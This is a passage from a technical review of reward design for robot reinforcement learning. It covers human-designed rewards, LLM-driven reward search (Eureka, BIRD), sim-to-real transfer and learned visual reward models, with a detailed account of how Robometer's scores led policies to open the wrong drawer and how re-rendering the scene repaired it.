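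When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards encoded the task correctly, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets just under 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, an agent that walks back and forth between water and food averages 0.62 per step if they are three steps apart, but 0.39 if they are nine steps apart. Under this reward, the best policy is therefore to eat when food and water are in neighbouring corners, but never to eat when they are in opposite corners. The same participant had pointed out during the session that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty could make it stay at the water.

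Most participants (83%) set their four numbers by asking how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the algorithm maximises this accumulated reward. An agent can collect more reward in the second-best situation than in the best one if it can stay there longer, as with the gripper that got more reward by rocking back and forth than by opening the drawer.

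Participants also often discarded rewards that would have worked better with another algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly lenient, since the earlier reward had to do better with only one algorithm, by a margin equal to 2% of the training steps. But some of the losses were large. One participant gave up a reward that averaged 138,092 fed steps with a standard algorithm for one that averaged 1,031.

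### Turning complaints into penalties

People can often recognise bad behaviour without knowing how to fix the reward. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method that relies on this ability. In each round, the algorithm trains the agent for a fixed number of steps and shows a person the agent's ten highest-scoring rollouts. These are useful to check because a rollout that scores well but looks wrong is direct evidence of a misspecified reward. The person marks where the unwanted behaviour starts and ends, and can explain the objection by naming a feature (such as speed), an action (such as changing lanes) or a simple rule (such as "more than five orders in a week").

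The explanation lets the algorithm learn from very few marks. For each marked stretch, ITERS generates 10,000 artificial ones that keep the part the person objected to and randomise the rest. If someone marked an arm for pulling too hard, for example, the copies would keep the force and vary the position of the gripper. A neural network learns from them to predict how often the person has marked similar behaviour. The next round of training then uses

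reward = original reward − λ × predicted number of marks

where the prediction covers the last few steps and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Potential-based shaping would leave the faulty optimum in place, but this term can change which policy is best.

In one test, an agent in a small grid lost 1 for every step forward, gained 1 for reaching the goal, and could turn without penalty. Taking the four steps to the goal would score −3, so the agent turned on the spot and scored 0. An average of three marks over 50 rounds was enough to correct this. A stock-ordering agent that ignored delivery costs needed about four marks. A simulated car that changed lanes too often needed 123, because there are many ways to weave through traffic. Low values of the strength λ often had too little effect, while the highest value tested slowed learning, perhaps because it penalised good actions too.

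A program supplied all the marks, and its rules matched the missing penalties exactly. A person might give the wrong explanation, which ITERS would then copy 10,000 times. Training also took many trials, even though it used few marks. The car trained for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours at ten steps a second, and a person would have had to watch up to 500 rollouts.

### Eight rewards at a time

Eureka uses a language model to both propose and revise reward functions. The model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward function whose policy scores best on the task. It then shows the model how the values of that function's terms changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

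*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of this process on a task where a simulated arm presses a button. All eight candidate rewards passed the checks for coding errors, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never pressed it. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model the history of that reward's terms for reaching, pressing and centring. The model used this history to write a revised reward.

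Comparing the eight rewards under the same algorithm and training budget rules out a too-hard task or too little training as the reason the worst reward had 0% success. A designer who had written only that reward might reasonably have blamed one of the two. The comparison does not show that the best reward would also do best with another algorithm.

Other systems differ in who judges the policies and how the search uses past results. Text2Reward takes written comments from a person. REvolve keeps several populations of rewards and ranks them by people's preferences between videos. RDA has a vision-language model score frames from each rollout, so it needs no task score. LaRes trains a separate agent for each reward but pools their experience and rescores it under every reward, so each agent can also learn from data the others collected.

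### Which refinements help

It was hard to know which ideas worked because the many variants were each tested differently. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt 14 published methods in a common framework called BIRD and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, feeding a patient and walking on two legs. Within each group of tasks, all six used the same learning algorithm. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds.

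REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks and RDA in the fourth, while none of the others consistently beat the rest. In this comparison, REvolve ranked rewards by the benchmark's own measures instead of human preferences. The sixth method, CARD, trains only one candidate per round. It used about a tenth of the training steps and did worse, but the gap was smaller than the researchers expected with so few steps.

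The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model summarised feedback
- judging candidates by task success
- showing the model its last four turns.

Giving the model the simulator's source code or tips on reward engineering had no clear benefit. Adding a few simple choices to RDA produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall. One of them had no access to benchmark scores during its search.

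Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. They also compared different ways of dividing a total of 16 candidate rewards among rounds. On seven of ten manipulation tasks, it made little difference whether the model wrote all 16 at once or over several rounds of revision. On the other three, including opening a drawer, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback helps on some harder tasks.

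Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own rewards. On the manipulation tasks, the distance between the two rose slightly on average over five rounds, even though the measure ignores potential-based shaping. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not reliably train better policies. The loop therefore seems to find rewards that work well with a particular learner, much as people did in the grid world, rather than recover a hidden correct reward.

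### High scores and strange movement

The benchmark's own rewards can also be wrong. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated whether the policy completed the task and whether it did so as they expected. The table shows how closely their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores, where 1 would mean that both gave the same order.

| Group of tasks | Rank correlation |
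|---|---|
| Arm manipulation | 0.78 |
| Simple moving robots | 0.57 |
| Helping a patient | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |

Of 67 humanoid policies, nine scored above 75% of the benchmark's success threshold. Raters found all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These scored about as well, so the problem was the benchmark's reward.

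In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Neither a person nor a vision-language model can measure this force from a video. A simulator can record it, but the search will still keep such a policy unless the score penalizes force heavily enough.

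The study was small, and its two raters agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83), but the force was measured and doesn't depend on their judgment. The vision-language model that judged rollouts for some of the methods had an average error almost twice as large on high-scoring policies as on the others, so its feedback becomes less useful as the search finds better policies.

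A wider search is also more likely to find a reward that exploits a gap in the score. Suppose one candidate in 20 leads to a policy that gets an excellent score by pressing too hard. The chance of finding at least one such candidate is 34% in a batch of eight and 87% in a full search of 40. If that policy scores highest, the system keeps its reward and builds the next round on it.

### Telling the model what went wrong

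Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tried to replace wide searches with diagnosis of specific faults. A language model writes one reward, the agent trains on it briefly, and a program checks for typical faults before the model tries again. One of the most damaging faults they describe is a reward for routine actions that outweighs the reward for finishing. In one case, an agent that got 0.02 for every step forward learned to walk in circles and reached its goal only about 5% of the time.

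They tested the method on small grid worlds where an agent has to complete several steps in order, such as fetching a key and opening a door. The table gives average success rates for two of these worlds. The last three rows show results with up to three short training runs and a revision after each unsuccessful one.

| What the language model received | Key and door | Key and corridor |
|---|---|---|
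| No language model, sparse reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| The task description, for a single attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Training results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Training results and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Training results, the list and a diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On the second task, asking for another attempt helped little, but providing the list of common faults helped a lot. The extra gain from a specific diagnosis was too uncertain to establish on either task. In a further test, the model received the list and complete documentation before its first attempt. Across three language models and two tasks, revision then changed success by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A designer with few trials can therefore get much of the benefit by giving the model this information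 at the start, which requires no extra training runs.

The program's diagnosis was sometimes wrong. It reported reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. But a dense reward is supposed to rise before the first success, so this pattern can also appear early in useful training. In a test with three runs, switching off this check raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%.

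The simulated running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The program reported reward hacking every time, and the model responded by removing reward terms that worked. The hopping agent ended with a return of 525, compared with 882 when it trained for the same number of episodes on the simulator's standard reward. A different check stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the agent's hopping. The agent's main problem was too little training, which revising the reward would not fix.

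### What a search would cost on a real arm

A full search in BIRD trains 40 policies for a million steps each on most tasks. At ten steps a second, a physical arm would have to move continuously for 46 days. On the tasks that involve a patient, each policy trains for 20 million steps, so a search would take about two and a half years at the same rate. A simulated search on the manipulation tasks took roughly five hours on eight virtual processors. Even the shorter method of Wang and colleagues used up to 4,500 episodes, which would take 60 hours at 48 seconds each.

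These figures are for policies that start with no skills. The pretrained policies of Dong and colleagues needed an average of 19 minutes of practice on a real arm, so a batch of eight rewards might take two and a half hours of motion, and a full search of 40 might take 13 hours. Testing each of the 40 policies 30 times would add 1,200 trials. Human corrections also make the rewards harder to compare, because an operator who steers the arm away from the wrong drawer makes a faulty reward look as good as a correct one. For a fair comparison, the operator would have to let the robot make its mistakes.

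### From the simulator to the robot

The usual solution is to revise the reward in simulation and transfer only the trained policy. DrEureka, an extension of Eureka, does this in three stages. It first searches for a reward as Eureka does, but with an instruction to favour safe, smooth motion. It then finds the range of each physical parameter, such as friction, over which the resulting policy still works. Finally, the language model uses these ranges to plan *domain randomisation*, which means training with randomly varied physical parameters so that the policy can't rely on one exact value. The real robot is needed only to compare the finished policies.

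In *DrEureka* (2024), a four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther on real terrain than one trained with a human-designed reward and randomisation settings. Another policy kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes. Both the reward and the randomisation differed from the human design, so these results do not show how much the reward contributed.

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the *sim-to-real gap* as the mismatch between two functions:

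simulated next state = f_sim(state, action, e)

real next state = f_real(state, action)

Here e stands for the simulator's parameters, such as mass. Domain randomisation varies e, which helps if some values of e make the simulator behave much like the real world, but it can't add an effect that the simulator lacks.

Some reward faults go uncorrected for the same reason. If the simulated cabinet is fixed to the floor, more candidates or rounds won't reveal that the arm can also move the handle, and so earn a reward, by dragging the whole cabinet. This is the lava problem again, with the simulator in place of the designer's map. Faults that depend on overheated motors or worn gears will also be missed if the simulator doesn't model heat or wear.

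In recent work, coding agents build the simulation as well as the reward. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, comments on one such project and warns that the robot then learns to exploit the simulation's assumptions, while real motors have friction, play in their gears and noisy sensors. An agent that builds both the simulation and the reward may also leave the same thing out of both. For example, if it doesn't consider that there could be a mug on top of the cabinet, the simulation will contain no mug and the reward will include no penalty for knocking one over.

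### Will simulation make real-world training unnecessary?

In the 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the same path as language models, which first learned by imitating text and then became far more reliable through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. Robots still learn mostly by imitation, and Vedder thinks people cannot keep correcting them by hand on every new task. He proposes turning real scenes into conventional simulations, training a policy there by reinforcement learning, and transferring it back to the real world.

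The strongest evidence for this view comes from World Labs, a company that is developing the technology. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies trained entirely in simulations of real workspaces. Robots using these policies handled cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of clutter, and on each of five tasks a robot ran for an hour without help. World Labs does not say how many attempts a robot made in that hour. If each attempt took 30 seconds and all 120 succeeded, the failure rate would be below about 2.5% with 95% confidence.

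World Labs also tested whether simulation can be used to choose between policies. It ran each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on hardware, on a task where two arms pass a cube between them. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and they failed in similar places in both. A search for better rewards only needs the simulator to rank candidates correctly, not to predict exact success rates. But success at a cube handover measures little of what people might want from a robot near a patient or a fragile object.

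Critics doubt that these results will extend to most tasks. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy without changes, but says the approach works less well for many other tasks. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, points out that it takes a lot of work to build a simulation with the properties that determine success. World Labs' policies used no real training data, but the company still had to record the robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task to build each simulation.

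Training on real robots also takes much less time than it used to. If 20 minutes of practice on the arm is enough, building an accurate simulation for that one task may take longer than the training it replaces. The real robot also learns with the actual friction of the plug or the drawer. In simulation, Xu and colleagues' policy could have learned to wiggle an Ethernet plug into place only if the simulator had modelled the contact accurately.

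Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, also has a commercial interest in the question. In his 2026 conference talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, he presents ways for robots to keep improving from their own experience at work. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that simulation can supplement real data but not replace it, partly because more capable models are better at telling the two apart and so transfer less from one to the other. One reader replied that enough variation in the simulator could reduce this problem, and that simulators may improve faster than the models.

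Whether a simulation is worth building depends largely on how often a laboratory can reuse it. It probably isn't worth building for a single 20-minute training run, but it could save months of work on the robot arm if the designer can use it to compare 40 rewards, measure forces that no camera shows and test each policy 2,000 times. A simulation can evaluate a reward only for the situations and effects it contains, which is why World Labs checked its rankings on hardware.

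## Can a general-purpose visual reward model replace a task-specific reward?

A general-purpose visual reward model can replace a task-specific reward on some short tasks, and real robots have learned from its scores with little human help. It is much less reliable when the scene contains a second object that the robot could act on in the same way. Training can then make both success and one particular failure more common, while the usual checks of the reward look good.

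A general-purpose visual reward model needs only camera images and a written instruction, so a laboratory could use it for every task instead of writing and testing a success detector for each one.

### Progress labels and reversed videos

Most of these models learn to predict *progress*, the fraction of the task completed so far. Successful demonstrations provide the labels with almost no extra work. If a demonstration has T frames and finishes the task in the last one, frame t gets the label t/T. Frame 25 of a 100-frame video of a drawer opening is therefore labeled 25% complete, even if the gripper has not reached the handle yet.

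Labels of this kind contain no failures. A network trained on them alone could learn that scores rise with time, and then reward an arm for moving aimlessly for long enough. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates failures by playing a demonstration up to frame i and then reversing it for k frames, so the labels rise to i/T and fall back to (i − k)/T. With 100 frames, i = 60 and k = 20, they rise to 0.60 and drop to 0.40. A reversed video of a gripper grasping a cup looks much like one of the gripper dropping it. The method also pairs videos with the wrong instruction and labels every frame in them 0. Only the first frame carries a position marker, which makes it harder for the network to predict progress by counting frames.

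The reversed videos helped the model recognise failure. On new simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts with the correct order. The rank correlation was 0.82 with the reversed videos and 0.56 without them.

They then trained a two-armed robot on five real tasks, three of which differed from the demonstrations in their objects, layout or wording. An hour of practice raised average success from 12% to 68%. A person still reset the scene and signalled each success, so the model replaced the dense reward but not the success detector. The success signal ended the rollout and added a bonus. Because the robot also receives its predicted progress as a reward at every step, the bonus has to exceed the reward it could collect by hovering near the goal.

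### Scoring shuffled frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), which uses an existing vision-language model instead of training a reward model. GVL prompts the model to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames are in order, the model tends to give steadily rising numbers, whatever the robot is doing. GVL therefore shuffles them so that the model has to base each estimate on the frame's content. The prompt still identifies the first frame, because a video of a drawer opening can look like one of a drawer closing when played backwards. Adding solved examples to the prompt can improve the estimates, even if the examples show a person or a different task.

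To compare models, Ma and colleagues introduced *value-order correlation* (VOC), which measures how closely a model's scores for a successful video follow the order of its frames. Scores that rose with every frame, whatever the video showed, would reach the maximum VOC of 1, so a high VOC is weak evidence that a model can recognise a failed attempt.

### Learning from failures

Public robot datasets consist mainly of successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turned some of them into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. *RoboReward* also cut videos short to show unfinished attempts. The resulting dataset, which includes human-scored rollouts from policy tests,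 has 45,072 training examples and was used to train two vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

RoboReward gives one score from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode. Lee and colleagues chose a graded score because, in simulation, policies learned faster from learned progress scores than from a learned yes-or-no judgement. On 2,831 test examples with human-checked scores, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini, the best of the general models they tested, was off by 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, by 0.906. Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Accuracy also varied greatly between robots, and the larger model's error reached 1.394 points on data from one two-armed system.

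Real failures are harder to use because they often have no clear progress label. An arm that lifts a cup and drops it could count as half finished or as back at the start, but either way it did worse than an arm that completed the task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains on such comparisons, learning to predict which of two videos better follows an instruction. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction, or a normal video and a partly reversed one.

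The model also learns to predict progress in each frame and whether the task is complete, and training minimises the sum of the three prediction errors. Once trained, it needs only one video. Its dataset contains more than a million rollouts from 21 types of robot.

Liang and colleagues tested how much each component helped on new scenes. The right-hand column of the table shows how well the model ranked failed, clumsy and successful attempts at the same task.

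| Training signal | VOC on successful videos | Kendall's τ for ranking attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed rollouts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking improved twofold while VOC hardly changed, as expected from the comparison with a clock. The two RoboReward models reached τ values of 0.50 and 0.47 on the same test.

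### What real robots learned from these scores

Both groups used the reward models' scores to train real robot arms, starting from pretrained policies. Lee and colleagues used the larger RoboReward model, while Liang and colleagues compared the smaller one with Robometer. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Robometer | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
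| Move a toy monkey onto a towel (Lee and colleagues) | 5% | 50% | – | 75% |
| Open a drawer (Lee and colleagues) | 10% | 80% | – | 90% |
| Single-stage task (Liang and colleagues) | 20% | 55% | 85% | – |
| Two-stage task (Liang and colleagues) | 20% | 20% | 70% | – |

Robometer also decided when each episode had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. The single-stage task took at most 45 minutes of training. These are good results for a reward that nobody adapted to the task, although with 20 trials the difference between 50% and 75% is only five successes.

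General-purpose reward models have done badly on other tasks. In *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026), training on unadapted Robometer scores cut a real robot arm's success rate at stacking cups from 45% to 5%, though adapting Robometer with failure data helped. Tian and colleagues found that ReWiND, GVL and another model all gave high scores to failures that people would penalise, and became less accurate as tasks became more complex.

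Liang and colleagues say RoboReward performed worse in their tests because it often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer is trained on mismatched instructions, which should make this less likely, but it still made the same kind of error with a cabinet that had several drawers.

### More success and more wrong drawers

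*CriticHack* (Luo et al., October 2026) started with a simulated arm trained only on demonstrations. The arm opened the middle drawer, as instructed, in 17.2% of rollouts. Another 14.1% were *wrong-object failures*, in which the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer, already partly open, at least 20 mm further. In the remaining 68.7%, the arm failed in other ways, usually after making little progress.

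They fine-tuned this policy on several rewards, using the same algorithm and number of rollouts for each. Robometer's reward was the probability of success it estimated from eight frames of the finished rollout. They compared this with a completion reward from the simulator, based on how far the middle drawer was open at the end. The table gives the change in each outcome in percentage points, averaged over three to five training runs.

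| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Under the completion reward, wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error, so training on true completion raised only success. All five Robometer runs increased both success and wrong-object failures. The two rewards moved the policy about equally far from its starting point, so Robometer's extra wrong-object failures were not simply the result of stronger training.

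The published reward, which Liang and colleagues used on their real arm, subtracts a penalty of 1 per step, adds the predicted progress, and drops the penalty once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In related drawer experiments, the probability reached this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also reached it earlier in those failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore ended the penalty sooner than opening the right one.

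Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka arm, in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before fine-tuning to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. The difference between the two rewards was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with completion. Counting only successes would therefore have shown an improvement from Robometer training and missed the rise in wrong drawers.

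### How an accurate model can miss the wrong drawer

A common test of a reward model is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On rollouts of the initial policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was barely better than guessing, at 0.539, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

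The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures in the test, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even a model that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would have reached 0.76 overall, because most failures were easy to recognise.

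Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to test what Robometer's score depended on. With "pick up the cup", scores for all the drawer videos fell to almost zero, so the score did depend on the type of task. With "open the top drawer", the average for videos in which the arm had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, when it should have fallen sharply. The average for videos of the top drawer stayed near 0.6. RoboReward also still scored the middle-drawer videos higher. Neither model could reliably connect the word "middle" or "top" with the correct drawer.

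### Why both outcomes become more common

A wrong-object failure does not have to score higher than a success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the rollouts it replaces. Luo and colleagues explain this with an idealised form of training that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy, and the *KL divergence* measures how far the new policy's mix of rollouts has moved from the initial mix. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small β allows stronger optimisation. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] to be the same for every rollout τ, which gives

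π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the frequency of each rollout by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose every success scores 0.60, every wrong-object failure 0.55 and every other failure 0.20. The following calculation uses β = 0.5 and the initial policy's shares.

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | exp(r/β) | Share × exp(r/β) | New share |
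|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 28% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 21% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 51% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common at the expense of the other failures. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all rollouts. Robometer's average scores in this study were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so this rule predicted both increases.

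Individual rollouts show the same pattern. In a second set of runs, which started from a policy with some prior training on learned rewards, Luo and colleagues compared rollouts with the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the initial failures that were not wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

Stronger optimisation can eventually help or do much more harm, depending on which outcome scores highest. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β, first with the scores above and then with the wrong-object score raised to 0.70.

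| β | Success, if wrong-object failures score 0.55 | Wrong-object failures | Success, if wrong-object failures score 0.70 | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 32% | 30% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 1% | 99% |

If successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, they eventually replace those failures, but if they score lower, the success rate first rises and then collapses. A designer tracking only the success rate could not tell the two cases apart early in training. The collapse also occurred in practice, in one of the study's simpler experiments, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that each tended to produce certain behaviour. After training on Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

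Real scores vary within each outcome, so under strong optimisation the few highest-scoring rollouts matter more than the averages. The formula also accounts only for changes in how often existing behaviour occurs, while full fine-tuning can create new behaviour. It is better at predicting which outcomes will become more common than by how much. For the main drawer experiment, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, but they rose by 10.2 over all eight Robometer runs, including a later repetition.

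### Predictions about stacking cubes

An explanation found after the fact can be made to fit almost any result, so Luo and colleagues made predictions for a different task before training. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Wrong stacks therefore replaced correct stacks, not some other failure. For this task, the relevant comparison was between the scores for stacking from each position.

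Robometer gave a stack a higher score when the arm had taken the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. When the decoy was almost the same red as the target, position affected the score more than the choice of cube did. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted more wrong stacks if the decoy was in the second position and no increase if the target was there.

Luo and colleagues also tested a mixture of near-red and blue decoys, with the target in the first position. Blue decoys scored very low. Applying the formula to each colour separately predicted more wrong stacks with the near-red decoy and fewer with the blue one. But the policy chooses the same position for both colours, and Robometer's average score across the two favoured the target's position. They therefore predicted no increase in wrong stacks with either decoy.

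| Target position | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong stacks before training | Wrong stacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Training on true success removed the wrong stacks in the first case too, so the task was not the obstacle. In the other two cases, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping two cubes on the table thus determined whether training with the same reward model improved performance or ruined it. A good result with a reward model in one layout is weak evidence that it will work in another.

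### Checking the reward before training

Before training, a laboratory can check whether a reward model is likely to reinforce wrong-object failures. It collects one batch of rollouts from the initial policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they could replace, training on that reward will probably make them more common. The check takes at most about a tenth as many rollouts as a single training run.

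The check was correct in all nine of the study's full fine-tuning experiments. It predicted an increase in five and did not predict one in the other four. Luo and colleagues made seven of these predictions before training. The check also produced a clear warning on real camera images. In videos of the physical arm before fine-tuning, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

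On the drawer task, comparing wrong-object failures only with successes would be a poor substitute for comparing them with the overall average. Across 24 noise patterns, the gap between the wrong-object average and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in wrong-object failures, while the initial AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10.

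The check works only for failures that somebody has thought to label and that the initial policy makes often enough to appear in the batch. That person also has to judge which rollouts an error could replace, and the answer differed between drawers and cubes.

### Putting the other drawers back

If the check gives a warning, the reward has to change. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking worse. Luo and colleagues instead removed the visible evidence that earned the wrong reward. After each simulated rollout, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its initial position, rendered the eight frames again, and scored the new images with Robometer. The robot and the middle drawer kept their positions from the rollout, so if the robot had opened the top drawer, the new images showed its arm pulling at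 nothing.

This cut the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average score for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, the new reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

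Two further tests support this explanation. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help. Training with no reward whenever another object had moved by more than 1 mm cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair requires no success labels or changes to the reward model, but it does require a simulator that records the position of every object, can move objects separately and can render the scene again. Someone also has to specify which objects the instruction names. A policy trained this way can be used on a physical robot, but a laboratory that trains directly on hardware has only the original video and would need to reconstruct the scene accurately to edit the video.

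Re-rendering also hides side effects. If the arm knocks over a mug that the instruction does not mention, the new frames show the mug standing upright, so the reward model cannot penalise the accident. The method would also be unsuitable if the reward depended on the robot moving an unnamed obstacle out of the way.

A small task-specific classifier worked about as well on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues trained it on the policy's own camera features from 384 rollouts, with success labels from the simulator. The table shows the results of training that started from the policy with some prior exposure to learned rewards.

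| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Task-specific classifier | +15.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Robometer multiplied by the classifier | +15.5 points | −0.6 points |

Once the classifier was available, adding Robometer brought no measurable benefit. On hardware, a person could provide 384 labels by watching videos, but the choice of rollouts may matter as much as their number. Earlier development runs supplied 288 of the 384, including runs of policies already trained on learned rewards. A laboratory starting a new task would not have such examples of how a policy exploits the reward.

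## Which extra data best repair a learned reward on a small budget?

Five to ten extra recordings per task, mostly of failures, can repair a learned reward enough to noticeably improve a real robot's performance. Recordings that are easy to collect seem to work almost as well as those that are harder to collect, although the robot tests so far are too small to show which work best. Adding more recordings can also do harm, and in one study 20 per task left the reward worse than no repair.

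### Why reward models overrate failures

Public robot datasets hold mostly successes, so they contain few examples of what a reward model should penalise. Tian and colleagues measured the effect of this on RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run unnamed policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They checked whether a reward model ranked pairs of attempts at the same task in the same order as the human scores, using only pairs whose scores differed. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

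They tested ReWiND, GVL and Tan and colleagues' Robo-Dopamine. On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. In a separate example from the researchers' own robot, two arms had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high rewards.

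Cameras can't record force or touch, but Tian and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the errors, because people can judge these behaviours without such signals.

### Putting failures in the prompt

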